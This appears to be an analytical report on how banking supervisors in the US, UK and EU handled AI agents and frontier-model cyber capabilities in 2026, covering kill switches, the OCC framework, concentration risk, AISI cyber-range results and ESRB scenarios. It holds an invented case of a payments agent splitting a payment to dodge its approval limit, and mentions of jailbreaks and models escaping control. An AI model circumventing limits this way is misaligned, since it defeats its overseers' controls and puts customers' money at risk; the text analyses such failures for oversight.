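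His answer is convincing about what the warning required, but less so about candour. An official who knows that a full summary will follow may not mention that a particular software company seems slow to release patches, though that could be the most useful thing a bank learns from the briefing. A short summary could avoid most of this problem by giving the date, the people present, the general threat and what the officials wanted the banks to do, while leaving out the software and the suppliers. A board needs little more than that to oversee the response.

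### What examiners were asking by October

The Reuters story of 13 October in Khaleej Times, which also covered the British recovery plans, describes questions that the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC had put to large, mid-sized and smaller banks, in writing and in conversation. The details come from two or three unnamed people, and all three agencies declined to comment.

Most of the questions were about AI agents. Supervisors asked whether banks used agents in cyber defence to identify, rank and respond to threats. They asked what limits banks placed on the agents, who monitored and approved the agents' actions, and whether banks could trace an agent's decisions afterwards. They also asked what would stop an agent from exceeding its authority, whether people still took part in important decisions, and how banks could shut an agent down.

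At the same time, American supervisors were asking banks to use frontier AI to find vulnerabilities and speed up patching. The two requests can conflict. An agent that isolates infected computers is most useful when it acts within seconds, so a bank that makes it wait for human approval loses much of the benefit. A bank that lets the agent act alone needs a reliable way to stop it, but stopping it during an attack removes part of the bank's defences.

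If a bank shuts down an AI agent in the middle of processing payments and has nothing to replace it, the shutdown is itself an incident. An interviewee in American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* recommends that a bank first slow the system down, then restrict what it can do, then require human approval, and only then stop it completely. The bank also has to decide in advance what counts as abnormal behaviour, or nobody will know when to begin.

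An examiner who asks only whether a bank has a kill switch will learn little. The examiner would learn more by asking when the bank last tested the switch, who had the authority to use it at night, and how many payments the test delayed.

Supervisors also asked whether banks used Chinese-developed technology, but Reuters does not give their reason. The same story mentions a report by the security company CrowdStrike that a person in China had probably used a Chinese-developed agent to hack South Korean banks. The attacker had also used Anthropic's Claude Code. The attacker's choice of tools doesn't show that a bank is less safe if it runs a Chinese model itself. Supervisors might more plausibly worry about hidden flaws in such a model, or about customers' data reaching a foreign company.

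A bank may not be able to answer the question from its own records. As Greenberg Traurig points out, many software companies build their products on another company's model, so a bank can depend on a developer with which it has no contract. For example, a bank that has never bought a Chinese model may still use one through its customer-service software. To answer accurately, it would have to ask its suppliers which models they use, and ask again whenever a supplier changes models.

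According to Reuters' sources, supervisors were still gathering information in October and were not yet telling banks what to do. This is consistent with the argument that supervisors should learn about the risks before giving instructions. But a bank with weak controls over its AI agents could have answered every question without being told whether its answers were good enough.

### The gap in the April guidance

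Banks had less written guidance on generative and agentic AI in the summer of 2026 than they might have expected. On 17 April, ten days after the meeting at the Treasury, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC replaced guidance on model risk from 2011, but they left generative and agentic AI out of the new version. Model risk is the danger that a bank makes bad decisions because a model is wrong or staff misuse it. Both versions tell banks to test their models, have independent staff challenge them, and keep checking them once they are in use.

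The guidance is about models that banks use themselves, so it didn't cover the attackers' models that Bessent and Powell had warned banks about. There was also a technical case for leaving the new systems out. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, defines a model as a method that turns data into quantitative estimates, such as the probability that a borrower will default. A bank can compare those estimates with the number of borrowers who later default, but it can't test an agent in the same way, because the agent's output may be a letter to a customer or a series of actions in the bank's systems.

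The agencies' definition also leaves out software that only follows fixed rules, unless it rests on statistical, economic or financial theory. A simple program that sends payments by such rules would therefore fall outside the guidance even if nobody called it AI. The OCC later gave such an agent as its example of a system that may be more dangerous than a sophisticated model.

Despite the exclusion, banks using agents still had to operate safely and soundly, protect customers and manage their suppliers. But in June, a bank that wanted to give an agent access to its payment system had no guidance from the three agencies on how to test the agent. The agencies promised to ask the public "in the near future" about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. In an opinion article, American Banker argued that the agencies had left bankers to sort out these matters for themselves.

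### What the OCC gave its examiners in November

The OCC addressed the gap on 4 November with *Super Intelligence* (Bulletin 2026-54, 2026) and an accompanying framework for examiners. The OCC issued the framework alone, whereas the April guidance was joint. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) describes it as the first AI-specific framework from a federal bank regulator. The framework covers national banks, federal savings associations and the federal branches and agencies of foreign banks. State bank supervisors had released their own framework in September through their national association, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026).

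A large banking group can therefore face different approaches to the same AI agent. The OCC, which supervises the group's national bank, has a framework for examining such agents. The Federal Reserve, which supervises the parent company, had not published an equivalent when Mayer Brown wrote. Reuters' account suggests that the three agencies were asking similar questions, so the difference may be smaller in practice.

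The framework consists of sixteen components under six headings, or "pillars". In OCC (2026), these are:

| Pillar | What an examiner considers |
|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system or agent may do |
| Risk | What happens if its output or action is wrong |
| Control | What prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions |
| Oversight | Who monitors it and who is accountable |
| Resilience | Whether the bank can contain a failure and recover while critical services continue |
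| Assurance | What evidence shows that the controls still work |

These overlap heavily with the questions about limits, monitoring, audit trails and shutdown that Reuters reported three weeks earlier. Either the banks' answers helped the OCC write the framework or examiners were already working from a draft. The OCC has not said which, or published the answers.

The OCC says that its framework sets no new requirements or expectations and that banks need not assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk, and banks need not define a separate risk appetite for it. The OCC words even its main principle tentatively, writing that a bank's "control intensity could increase" with the possible consequences of an AI agent's failure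 or misuse. An examiner who wants a bank to tighten its controls will have to rely on an existing law or on evidence that the bank's practice is unsafe.

This caution has advantages. The OCC expects to update the framework regularly, which is easier if banks haven't spent large sums complying with the first version. A small bank that uses AI only to summarise documents can also show an examiner that it doesn't need a large bank's controls. Lawyers are nevertheless advising banks to prepare. Greenberg Traurig, for example, suggests keeping a list of AI systems with the owner, supplier and permissions of each.

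The term "super intelligence" comes from Executive Order 14434. In its framework, the OCC cites the order for the definition and for its support for the "reasonable adoption" of AI. Jones Day draws a closer connection, describing the framework's purpose "as mandated by" the order. The OCC also says that it used AI to help prepare the framework and that a human reviewed, edited and approved the text.

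### A payments agent under the "purpose" pillar

In this invented example, a bank uses an agent to repair failed business payments. When a payment fails because of a small mistake, such as two transposed digits in an account number, the agent corrects the mistake and resends the payment. Crowell & Moring reproduce the OCC's illustrative risk tiers, which put an autonomous payment agent in the highest tier, "critical". One reason is that money is hard to recover once it has gone to the wrong account.

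Under the first pillar, a bank may document an agent's purpose before putting it to work. Mayer Brown list what the OCC suggests the document could cover, and our bank might fill it in like this:

| What the bank documents | The bank's answer |
|---|---|
| What the agent is for | Correcting account details on failed domestic business payments of up to $10,000, and resending them |
| What it is not for | Adding a payee, changing an amount, or releasing a payment that the fraud team has stopped |
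| Who or what may start it | The payments team, but no customer and no other AI agent |
| What it may access | The queue of failed payments and each customer's existing list of payees |
| When a person must step in | When a payee's name does not match the account, or after 40 repairs in an hour |

The OCC suggests that a bank state these limits in testable terms. Nobody could tell when an agent had broken a rule like "Repairs small payments safely." With a limit of $10,000, the bank's staff can give the agent failed payments of $9,999 and $10,001 and check that it sends the first and refers the second to a person, as our agent does.

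One Friday evening, a customer's $14,000 payment to a supplier fails. The agent corrects the account number and sends the money as two payments of $7,000. The supplier gets the full amount on time, and the customer is pleased.

An examiner could still treat this as a control failure, because the OCC writes that activity outside the approved purpose may be one "even when the resulting output or action appears reasonable". The agent was not allowed to change amounts, and by splitting the payment it avoided the limit that should have brought in a person. The limit is ineffective if the agent can do this, because it could send $400,000 in $10,000 pieces within an hour before it reached 40 repairs and the bank stopped it.

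The examiner might find the problem by comparing the agent's log with the document. The bank could then move the limit from the agent's instructions into the payment system and apply it to the total paid under each customer's original order. The agent could no longer avoid the limit by splitting a payment, because the system would block the second half. The staff would add a $14,000 payment to their tests.

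The bank might instead ask an employee to approve every repair. At 40 repairs an hour, the employee would have 90 seconds for each. This is probably long enough to compare a name with an account, but perhaps not to notice that two payments were originally one. The OCC warns against approval that amounts to little more than a click, according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”*. A reviewer needs enough time, information and authority to refuse a repair.

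The bank would also have to revisit the document after a material change. It would know about a change it made itself, such as letting the agent repair foreign payments, but it might not know if the supplier replaced the agent's underlying model overnight. The new model could pass the old tests and still find a different way around a limit. The bank's contract can require the supplier to announce such changes in advance, and the bank can test the agent again before it handles real money.

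If the bank had written no such document, the examiner could raise the omission with management but could not call it a breach of the framework. According to Crowell & Moring, new OCC and FDIC standards allow a formal finding, known as a "matter requiring attention", only for an actual breach of law or an imprudent practice that threatens the bank's finances seriously enough.

Customers may also use their own agents to make payments, and the bank cannot set the purpose of those agents. Suppose a customer tells her agent to pay the electricity bill and it pays a fraudster who sent a convincing false invoice. Under Regulation E, the federal rule on consumers' electronic payments, much depends on whether she authorised the transfer. Crowell & Moring say that giving the agent access to her account does not by itself settle that question. Her instructions, how the agent got into the account and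 who operated the agent also matter. The bank may have no record of her instructions, because she gave them to another company's software.

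## The case for binding rules on shared risks

People who want binding rules argue that a supervisor who sets expectations for one firm at a time can't control a risk that many firms share through the same models, cloud providers and software. For example, an American examiner might find that one bank's payments agent splits payments to get round a limit. If the fault lies in the underlying model and twenty banks use that model, twenty agents may do the same thing at the same time. Supervisors can get each bank to restrict its own agent, but no bank can repair the model, and no bank has much reason to give it up just because its competitors use it too.

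### Twenty banks and one component

In a hypothetical example, each of twenty banks has a 2% chance of an outage in any quarter. If the outages are independent, the chance that ten or more banks have one in the same quarter is about 1.6 in a trillion. If every outage comes from one component that all the banks use, the chance that all twenty have an outage together is 2%.

The expected number of outages is 0.4 in both cases. A supervisor who reviews each bank separately will find a 2% risk at all twenty banks in either case and miss the difference. The table also includes an intermediate case, in which four components fail independently and each serves five banks.

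| What the banks run on | Expected outages | No outage at all | Five or more banks out | Ten or more banks out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty separate systems | 0.4 | 67% | about 1 in 26,000 | about 1.6 in a trillion |
| Four components, five banks on each | 0.4 | 92% | 7.8% | 0.23% |
| One component for all | 0.4 | 98% | 2% | 2% |

Moving from one component to four makes it much less likely that half the sector fails, but almost four times as likely that at least five banks fail. The change is worthwhile if the damage grows faster than the number of banks affected. It probably does, because a customer whose bank is down can often pay from an account at another bank, unless that one is down too.

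Past incidents can mislead a supervisor about shared risks. If firms use separate systems, there will be an outage somewhere in about one of every three quarters. If they all rely on a single component, there is a 45% chance of no outage in ten years, so the more dangerous sector will often have the better record.

Cloud providers point out that a specialist's system may fail less often than a bank's own, which is a good answer to part of this concern. Suppose the shared component has a 0.2% chance of failing each quarter. Expected outages then fall by 90%, and all twenty banks fail together about once in 125 years. Sharing would still do more damage overall if losing all twenty banks at once were more than ten times as bad as twenty separate outages. Nobody has measured how much worse it would be, and the answer will differ between payments and, say, mortgage applications.

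### What the theorems prove

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, prove a general version of the example. Both work in the Federal Reserve System, but the paper is preliminary and the views are their own. They consider a large number of AI agents built on one foundation model, a general model that companies adapt for many purposes. The harm an agent does has two parts:

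harm = a × J + ξ

J is the shock from the shared model, which equals M if the shock happens (with probability p) and zero if it doesn't. The agent's exposure to the shock is a, and ξ is the harm from its own errors, which averages μ. Nagaraj and Lee then calculate the expected shortfall, a common measure of extreme risk. At a level τ of 95%, it is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. As the number of agents grows, the expected shortfall of the average harm approaches

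M × p / (1 − τ) + μ

For our twenty banks, M is 1 (the bank is out), p is 0.02 and μ is zero. This gives 0.02 / 0.05, or 0.4, so in the worst 5% of quarters an average of eight of the twenty banks are down. The formula doesn't contain the number of banks, so adding more does not reduce this share. With separate systems, the average is about two banks, and as a share of the sector it falls towards 2% as the sector grows.

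This result is a theorem that holds if the agents' own errors are independent of one another and of the shock, their exposures average 1, and p is no greater than 1 − τ. The reasoning closely follows an established model of why many borrowers default in the same recession. But the theorem does not show how large p is for any real AI model. Nagaraj and Lee chose all their numbers for illustration and regard estimating them from real data as an unsolved problem.

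Some of their other theorems need more debatable assumptions. One assumes a deliberate attacker whose prize grows with the number of agents on a shared model while the cost of the attack stays the same. Each new agent then makes an attack more likely. In one illustration, the probability of an attack is the number of agents divided by 2,000, so it rises from 1% with 20 agents to 2% with 40. A provider that spends more on security as it grows would weaken this effect.

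They also prove that detection can't reduce the shared risk of irreversible harm, but this result follows mostly from their assumption that detection comes only after the harmful action. The assumption is reasonable for a payment that nobody can reverse, but less so for an outage, because a bank that notices the problem quickly can restore service sooner.

The theorem most relevant to binding rules shows that a bank spends too little on preventing break-ins, because prevention also protects the banks connected to it and the bank gets no benefit from their safety. In a simulated network of 200 firms with invented parameters, making every firm spend the amount that was best for the whole network reduced expected harm by 39%. Pollution and vaccination involve the same problem. A supervisor's request to spend more doesn't remove it, because the bank still pays the whole cost of prevention and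 receives only part of the benefit.

### Limits and surcharges on concentration

Nagaraj and Lee use these results to propose capping how far firms depend on the same suppliers, or charging for that dependence. They have not proved that this is the best policy. It would go further than British and EU rules, which already require an assessment of that dependence.

A cap would limit how much of the sector could rely on one supplier for an important service. If at most five of our twenty banks could use the same component, fifteen would have to switch, and somebody would have to decide which ones. A surcharge would avoid that decision, because each bank would pay more as its supplier's share of the sector rose, and the banks that could switch most cheaply would do so first. The closest precedent for a surcharge is the extra capital that the world's most systemically important banks have to hold.

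Capital can cover a bank's losses but can't restart a payment system. Nagaraj and Lee themselves argue that no buffer protects against harmful actions by AI the way capital protects against bad loans. A surcharge would therefore have to work by changing which supplier banks choose, and it would fail if they simply paid it. Nagaraj and Lee don't suggest a rate for the surcharge or a level for the cap.

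Moving to another supplier may also reduce shared risk less than it seems to. Four cloud providers may all use the same open-source library, in which case our four components count as one. Nagaraj and Lee prove that even agents with nothing in common can fail together if they copy one another more under stress, for instance by selling because others are selling. Using different models would not prevent this. A cap would also cost money, since a bank that keeps a second model ready has to test both, and a small bank may struggle to test even one.

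### Buffers for AI developers

Supervisors could instead act further up the supply chain, where one correction would protect every bank. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a system for the models that developers use internally, which are often more capable than those they sell. In Mehta's example, a jailbreak (a way of getting a model to ignore its restrictions) found at one developer may work on similar systems at others before any of them has finished its own review.

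Developers, outside testers and researchers would report to a government clearing house on dangerous capabilities, security breaches and signs that a model was escaping control. The clearing house would rank the reports and pass each to a standing group of specialists, such as a cyber group, whose first steps were already agreed. Mehta wants these groups to be independent of the developer involved.

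The other half of his system adapts the capital rules for banks. A developer would have to take more precautions as a model became riskier, such as isolating it from networks, restricting its tools, slowing its deployment or paying for independent audits. Three measures would determine how many:

- **Compute at risk** multiplies the computing power used in training by the model's autonomy and by its reach into other systems.
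- **Red-team hours** count the time that experts have spent attacking the model, weighted by their independence and access.
- **The robustness score** indicates how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

Under Mehta's provisional weights for the second measure, 1,000 hours by fully independent testers count as 200 if the testers can only send the model prompts. If they can examine the model's internals, 400 hours count in full. A developer that allowed only prompts would therefore need five times as many hours to get the same credit.

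The first measure is flawed for this purpose because Mehta scores autonomy and reach relative to the most autonomous and most widely used systems of the day. When a competitor releases a more autonomous system, an older model's score falls even though the model is no less dangerous to a bank.

Under Mehta's proposal, developers whose failure would have the widest consequences would face stricter requirements, as the largest banks do. Requirements would also tighten for all developers when capabilities were advancing quickly. Mehta sketches exercises to test the proposal and would begin with a voluntary pilot that might later become law. He suggests that the US Bureau of Industry and Security and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation run the pilot, but acknowledges that neither has the power to make developers report incidents.

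### A shared record of incidents

*Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* (Gupta, Papyshev and Kwok, 2025) proposes a global database where financial regulators would file serious AI trading incidents. Firms already report such incidents to their own regulators in confidence, so a regulator in Tokyo may not learn that the same kind of system failed in Frankfurt. An incident would qualify if AI-driven trades moved a price by more than 5%, or if trading volume differed by more than 20% from its 30-day average. Each report would have 15 compulsory fields and use percentages instead of amounts to protect firms' secrets.

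A test of the design used 2,999 synthetic incidents modelled on published cases. In these incidents, the type of AI system affected trading behaviour much more than the country did, but this may reflect how the incidents were generated. The test shows that an analyst could search for patterns in such a database, but it can't show that the patterns exist in real markets.

Their proposal covers trading and would need a major change before it could help with cyber attacks. To protect firms, it leaves out the date and time of every incident. Without those, twenty outages on one morning, which point to a common cause, would look the same as twenty spread over five years, which probably don't. A database of outages could instead keep the dates and times and be open only to regulators.

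Incident reporting is mandatory for financial firms in both Britain and the EU, and the Financial Stability Board has published a common format for reports. But regulators still have no duty to pool these reports across borders.

### What already binds suppliers

Europe already has binding rules for some shared suppliers. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs) designate technology companies as critical and oversee them directly. The first list had 19 companies. National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector* names eight of them: the European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM, Bloomberg, the London Stock Exchange Group, Orange and Tata Consultancy Services.

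The overseers can demand documents, inspect premises and impose daily penalties on a supplier that obstructs them. They have less power over what the supplier does next. They issue recommendations, and the supplier has 60 days to agree to follow them or explain why it won't. As a last resort, national supervisors can order banks to stop using the supplier. That would be hard to do with a large cloud provider because it could cause the disruption the rules are meant to prevent.

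In their July statement advising firms on frontier AI, the ESAs also said they had asked relevant critical service providers how they identified the new risks and what they had done about them. The ESAs used the answers to set priorities for their 2027 oversight plan. They have started to add AI risks to their examination method and expect the 2027 examinations to assess how prepared the providers are. This will test whether a cloud company can withstand attackers who use AI, but it won't bring the developers of the attackers' models under oversight.

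Britain's regime for critical third parties comes from a 2023 act, and its rules took effect in January 2025. The Treasury designates the suppliers, and the Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA oversee them jointly. The regulators normally recommend candidates, but HM Treasury (2024) noted that it could also designate a supplier without a recommendation. On 13 July 2026 it made the first four designations, which covered Oracle and the cloud businesses of Microsoft, Google and Amazon. On 17 November it added BlackRock (for its investment platform Aladdin), the data company Bloomberg, and three providers of payment and other financial technology, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3.

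A designated supplier must test its resilience, assess itself regularly and report major incidents, according to Verdict's *UK to regulate major cloud firms to boost financial system resilience* (2026). It must also follow six fundamental rules, which Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’* compares to the broad principles for financial firms. The regulators can make and enforce rules for these suppliers, so in this respect the British regime is stronger than the European one.

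Both regimes address the main complaint about expectations, because the authorities deal directly with the company that many banks share. When the UK regime began, Nikhil Rathi of the FCA said of such suppliers that "a single failure can reverberate across the financial system," according to International Adviser's *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services*. But neither regime limits how many banks may use one supplier. In our example, they try to reduce the 2% while leaving all twenty banks on the same component.

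### How far the regimes reach AI developers

When Nagaraj and Lee wrote in August 2026, no regime had designated a foundation model provider as a critical third party. Britain's designation of nine companies in November did not change this, because none of them is primarily an AI developer.

The regimes may cover some models through cloud providers. Microsoft, Google and Amazon all rent AI models to business customers on the same platforms that host banks' systems. But British oversight covers only a supplier's systemic services, according to *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026). If the regulators count data storage as systemic but not access to a model, the model stays outside that oversight. A bank that buys its model directly from a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic uses a supplier that the British authorities don't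 oversee at all.

Nagaraj and Lee argue that a widely shared model already meets the usual tests for designation, which are how important the service is, how hard it is to replace and how many firms rely on it. This is right in principle, but the case for designation depends on what banks use the model for. If every bank in a country used one model only to summarise meetings, losing it would not stop payments. The case becomes strong once several large banks let agents on the same model approve or send payments. The authorities would need to know when that happened, but British regulators will not start collecting standard information about firms' suppliers until March 2027.

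The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate their models, including by attacking them, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The ESAs cite these binding duties as part of the protection that banks already have. The duties help guard against a dangerous model, but they don't oblige a developer to keep a model running for the banks that depend on it. Under the Act, a developer could lawfully withdraw a faulty model overnight and leave a dozen banks without their fraud checks. The European Commission's AI Office enforces these duties, not the financial supervisors.

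Extending the rules to more suppliers may not catch every shared fault. Reed and colleagues, who want regulation to cover the whole AI supply chain, point out that some risks come from how several companies' products interact and appear only when a bank uses the system. An overseer could therefore inspect each supplier and find nothing wrong.

### Calls from Parliament

British parliamentarians had asked for stronger measures before Anthropic announced Mythos. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee published a report on AI in financial services that criticised the Bank of England, the FCA and the Treasury for a "wait-and-see" approach that could expose consumers and the financial system to serious harm. The committee called for AI-specific stress tests and urged the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties. The regime for critical third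 parties had been in force for a year by then, and the Treasury had not yet designated any firms.

The authorities have since done part of what the committee wanted. The Treasury designated the four cloud companies in July, and *Government announces first critical third party designations* (Financial Institutions News, 2026) mentioned the committee's report in its coverage. Rachel Blake, the economic secretary to the Treasury, wrote to the committee about the designations on 10 July and said that more would follow (Treasury Committee, *Correspondence from Economic Secretary to the Treasury on Critical Third Parties Regime*, 2026). The Bank's plan to include a frontier AI scenario in its 2027 stress test partly meets the committee's other request. But the Treasury has not designated any specialist AI developer.

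Other members want a general law on AI. In December 2025 more than 100 MPs and peers backed a campaign by the pressure group ControlAI for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, had introduced a bill in March 2025 to create an AI authority, but private members' bills seldom pass without the government's support. These demands go well beyond banks and would need an act of Parliament, whereas the Treasury can already designate an AI developer by regulations under the 2023 act.

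### Whether neutral rules adapt faster

The authorities reply that rules work best when they don't depend on a particular technology. The ESAs describe the EU's framework as "technology-neutral" and a "solid foundation" for dealing with the new models. DORA's general duties, like the British rules on outcomes, covered Mythos from the day of the announcement.

The ESAs have a point, as the AI Act shows how a more specific rule can become outdated. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, but developers may learn to build equally dangerous models with fewer. Mehta's measures would also need constant revision, and a rule written around the models of April 2026 might already have missed those of September. The ESAs weaken their argument a little by naming the AI Act, a law about one technology, beside DORA as part of the solid foundation.

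A technology-neutral rule can still be binding, and it can apply to a supplier as easily as to a bank. DORA's oversight of cloud companies is neutral, binding and applied to suppliers. A cap on the share of banks that may rely on one supplier need not mention AI either. The case for neutrality is therefore an argument against rules that measure a model's computing power or autonomy, but hardly against limiting concentration or designating an AI developer for oversight.

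Neutral rules can also be slow to take effect. Under the British regime, three years passed between the act and the first designation. The second group followed four months later, so the Treasury could probably add an AI developer fairly fast if banks came to depend on one. This is a stronger argument for asking now which payments and fraud checks run on which models than for imposing caps before anyone knows the answer.

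The shared risk that worried the authorities in April, a flaw in software that every bank uses, is harder to address with any of these measures. No regulator could sensibly designate, fine or inspect the volunteers who maintain an open-source library. The authorities could require banks and cloud companies to help pay for its upkeep, since they all benefit from it. Otherwise they can only make each bank better at patching and recovery, which is the aim of existing expectations.

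## Whether frontier AI has changed the threat enough to need new measures

Better patching and recovery may not be enough if the new models have changed the threat itself. In July the ECB told banks that the models speed up and enlarge existing risks, which would mean that banks mainly need to do what they should already be doing, only faster. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) called the models a "paradigm shift" and saw no fully effective framework for containing the risk. If it is right, banks could be overwhelmed at the same time even if they do all this.

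### How far the two claims are compatible

The claims conflict less than their wording suggests. The ESRB accepts that the models amplify dangers it identified in 2020, including the speed and scale of cyber attacks. The ECB doesn't deny that an old risk can become much more dangerous as it grows.

The ECB and the ESRB are also writing about different problems. The ECB wrote to individual banks, for which a break-in through an unpatched server is a familiar problem. The ESRB's remark about the missing framework concerns many such break-ins at once. One bank under attack can hire outside specialists to help it recover, but if fifty banks need them in the same week, there may not be enough.

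"Fully effective" is also a high standard. No framework was fully effective against cyber attacks before Mythos, so the lack of one now doesn't prove that the authorities need new measures. The ESRB itself mostly points to existing EU laws and asks for more cooperation.

The main disagreement is over whether banks can keep up by acting separately. The ESRB writes that defensive efforts by individual entities would not be enough, whereas the ECB asked each bank for its own plan.

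### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

The best public evidence of what the models can do comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests them on cyber ranges, simulated networks built for practising attacks. One range, The Last Ones, involves a 32-step attack on a company network, from reconnaissance to complete takeover. The ESRB's July analytical note, *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), gives an estimate of 20 hours for a human attacker. Models released at the end of 2025 completed an average of about 11 steps, or 34% of the range.

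In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version did so in 6 of 10 in May. Ten attempts are too few to show that the newer version was better, because two equally good versions would differ by that much more than a third of the time. Luck is a much less likely explanation for the progress from 11 steps to 32.

AISI also tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In May it estimated that this length was doubling about every 4.2 months on software tasks from the research organisation METR, counting only lengths at which models succeed 80% of the time. On AISI's own cyber tasks, the newest models were ahead of the earlier trend.

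AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes The Last Ones as a small, weakly defended network. Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range so far, took five months to build, and AISI planted no route through it. The security company SpecterOps helped with the design and the NCSC helped review it. The range imitates a company doing sensitive research, with separate Windows networks for its offices, administrators and researchers. The model starts without login details and has to recover the scrambled password of the research network's chief administrator account.

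AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve its hardened cyber range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, AISI announced that two had. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

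The way the models succeeded is the best evidence for the ESRB's view. They formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools. AISI had not seen this on its earlier ranges. A bank's checks for known weaknesses don't cover techniques that a model invents during an attack.

Yet the NCSC's conclusion was much closer to the ECB's. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, wrote that the tools, standards and frameworks needed for protection already exist, and that only the urgency is new (Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*). But the agency also advised organisations to treat any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated. A bank could therefore have the right kinds of defences but badly underestimate how much of each it needs.

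### What a simulated network leaves out

Zero Energy had automated protection on its computers, but nobody was monitoring them. A large bank has security staff who should notice when something probes its internal systems for 15 hours, and who can disconnect the affected machines. AISI didn't test whether the models could avoid such a team, and Haigh said the results were not evidence that they could.

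AISI also switched off the models' safeguards against helping with attacks. A real attacker would have to get round these safeguards or use a model without them. AISI turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords because it worked badly in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach internal services without first breaking in from outside. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's description of this as "a position of assumed compromise". The results are therefore better evidence of what a model can do inside a network than of how easily it can get in.

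Taking over an administrator's account is also only part of an attack on a bank. To stop payments for days, the attacker would have to find and disable the systems that send them, disable the standby systems, and damage the backups. Zero Energy didn't include any of these steps.

The simulated company had no employees to trick, no forgotten servers and no cloud accounts, all of which could make a real bank easier to attack. Haigh thought the simulated company might be more secure than many real networks. AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), because it believes the models can do more than it observed. Human guidance or a larger budget might also improve the results. At $168 a run, an attacker could afford many failed attempts.

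The tests show that a capability GPT-5.6 Sol lacked was reliable in its successors, at least under these conditions. However, 12 successes out of 12 do not establish the probability that a model would break into a particular bank.

### Why the patch queue grows

The ESRB's argument depends more on time than on the sophistication of attacks, because models can now write an exploit within hours while banks still have to test each patch. The patch also helps the attacker, because a model can compare the old and new versions of a program to find what the maker changed, and therefore where the flaw is.

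Suppose a bank takes five days to test and install a patch. If attackers need ten days to write the exploit, the bank finishes with five days to spare. If they need only six hours, the bank is exposed for almost five days. The ESRB calls this period an "unpatchable" time window.

A separate problem is that patches can arrive faster than a bank can test them. For example, if a bank received 40 critical patches a week and its staff could test 25, the backlog would grow by 15 a week and reach 120 after eight weeks. If staff tested patches in order of arrival, the next one to arrive would wait almost five weeks.

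The bank could handle 20 patches a week without a lasting backlog, but with 40 it falls further behind every week. The ECB and the ESRB can therefore both be right about this bank, because each patch presents an old problem but together they exceed what the bank can handle.

The bank has several ways to respond, and all have a cost:

- It can hire more testers. Testing 40 patches a week would only stop the backlog from growing. To clear it in another eight weeks, the bank would have to test 55 a week, more than twice as many as before.
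- It can install the other 15 each week untested. If each has a 1% chance of causing an outage, the chance of at least one outage over the eight weeks is about 70%.
- It can test the most dangerous first. This works well until most of them are dangerous, and the ESRB warns that attackers may combine several minor flaws that the bank has left for later.

Untested changes can do as much harm as an attack. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world. The ESRB cites estimates that the outage cost Fortune 500 companies alone more than $5 billion.

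The example probably overstates the problem for a well-organised bank, which can postpone patching a program that runs only on an isolated machine. It can also block access to a vulnerable service while it tests the patch. But Haigh advises dealing with vulnerabilities in internet-connected systems within hours, which leaves little time for testing. The ESRB explains how a backlog could arise but doesn't show that banks have one, because it gives no figures for how many critical patches they receive or can test.

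### The ESRB's hypothetical scenarios

The ESRB's July note, which uses data up to 1 June, ends with three hypothetical scenarios. The ESRB says it attaches no likelihood to them.

In the mildest scenario, criminals use frontier models to rob small banks and crypto companies. Authorities have to wind up one bank, and some crypto companies go bankrupt, but the financial system keeps working. Frightened customers of small banks move their money to larger ones.

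In another scenario, foreign intelligence services enter most large EU banks and financial authorities within three months and stay there. Payments continue as normal. The damage comes slowly, as foreign competitors use the stolen information to win business.

In the worst scenario, a hostile state obtains a frontier model. Intelligence agencies know it has the model but expect attacks on defence, energy and water. The state instead attacks payment and settlement systems while spreading false information to frighten the public, then leaks the model so that criminals and activists can join in. Backup arrangements fail, and the damage to the financial sector is severe.

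This last scenario is a reasonable subject for a crisis exercise, because it helps authorities find out what they would need from one another, but it is weak evidence for the paradigm shift. The ESRB assumes that the backup arrangements cannot cope, which is the point in dispute. The outcome also depends on a hostile state and a mistake by intelligence agencies, neither of which follows from better models.

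### The attacks on South Korean financial firms

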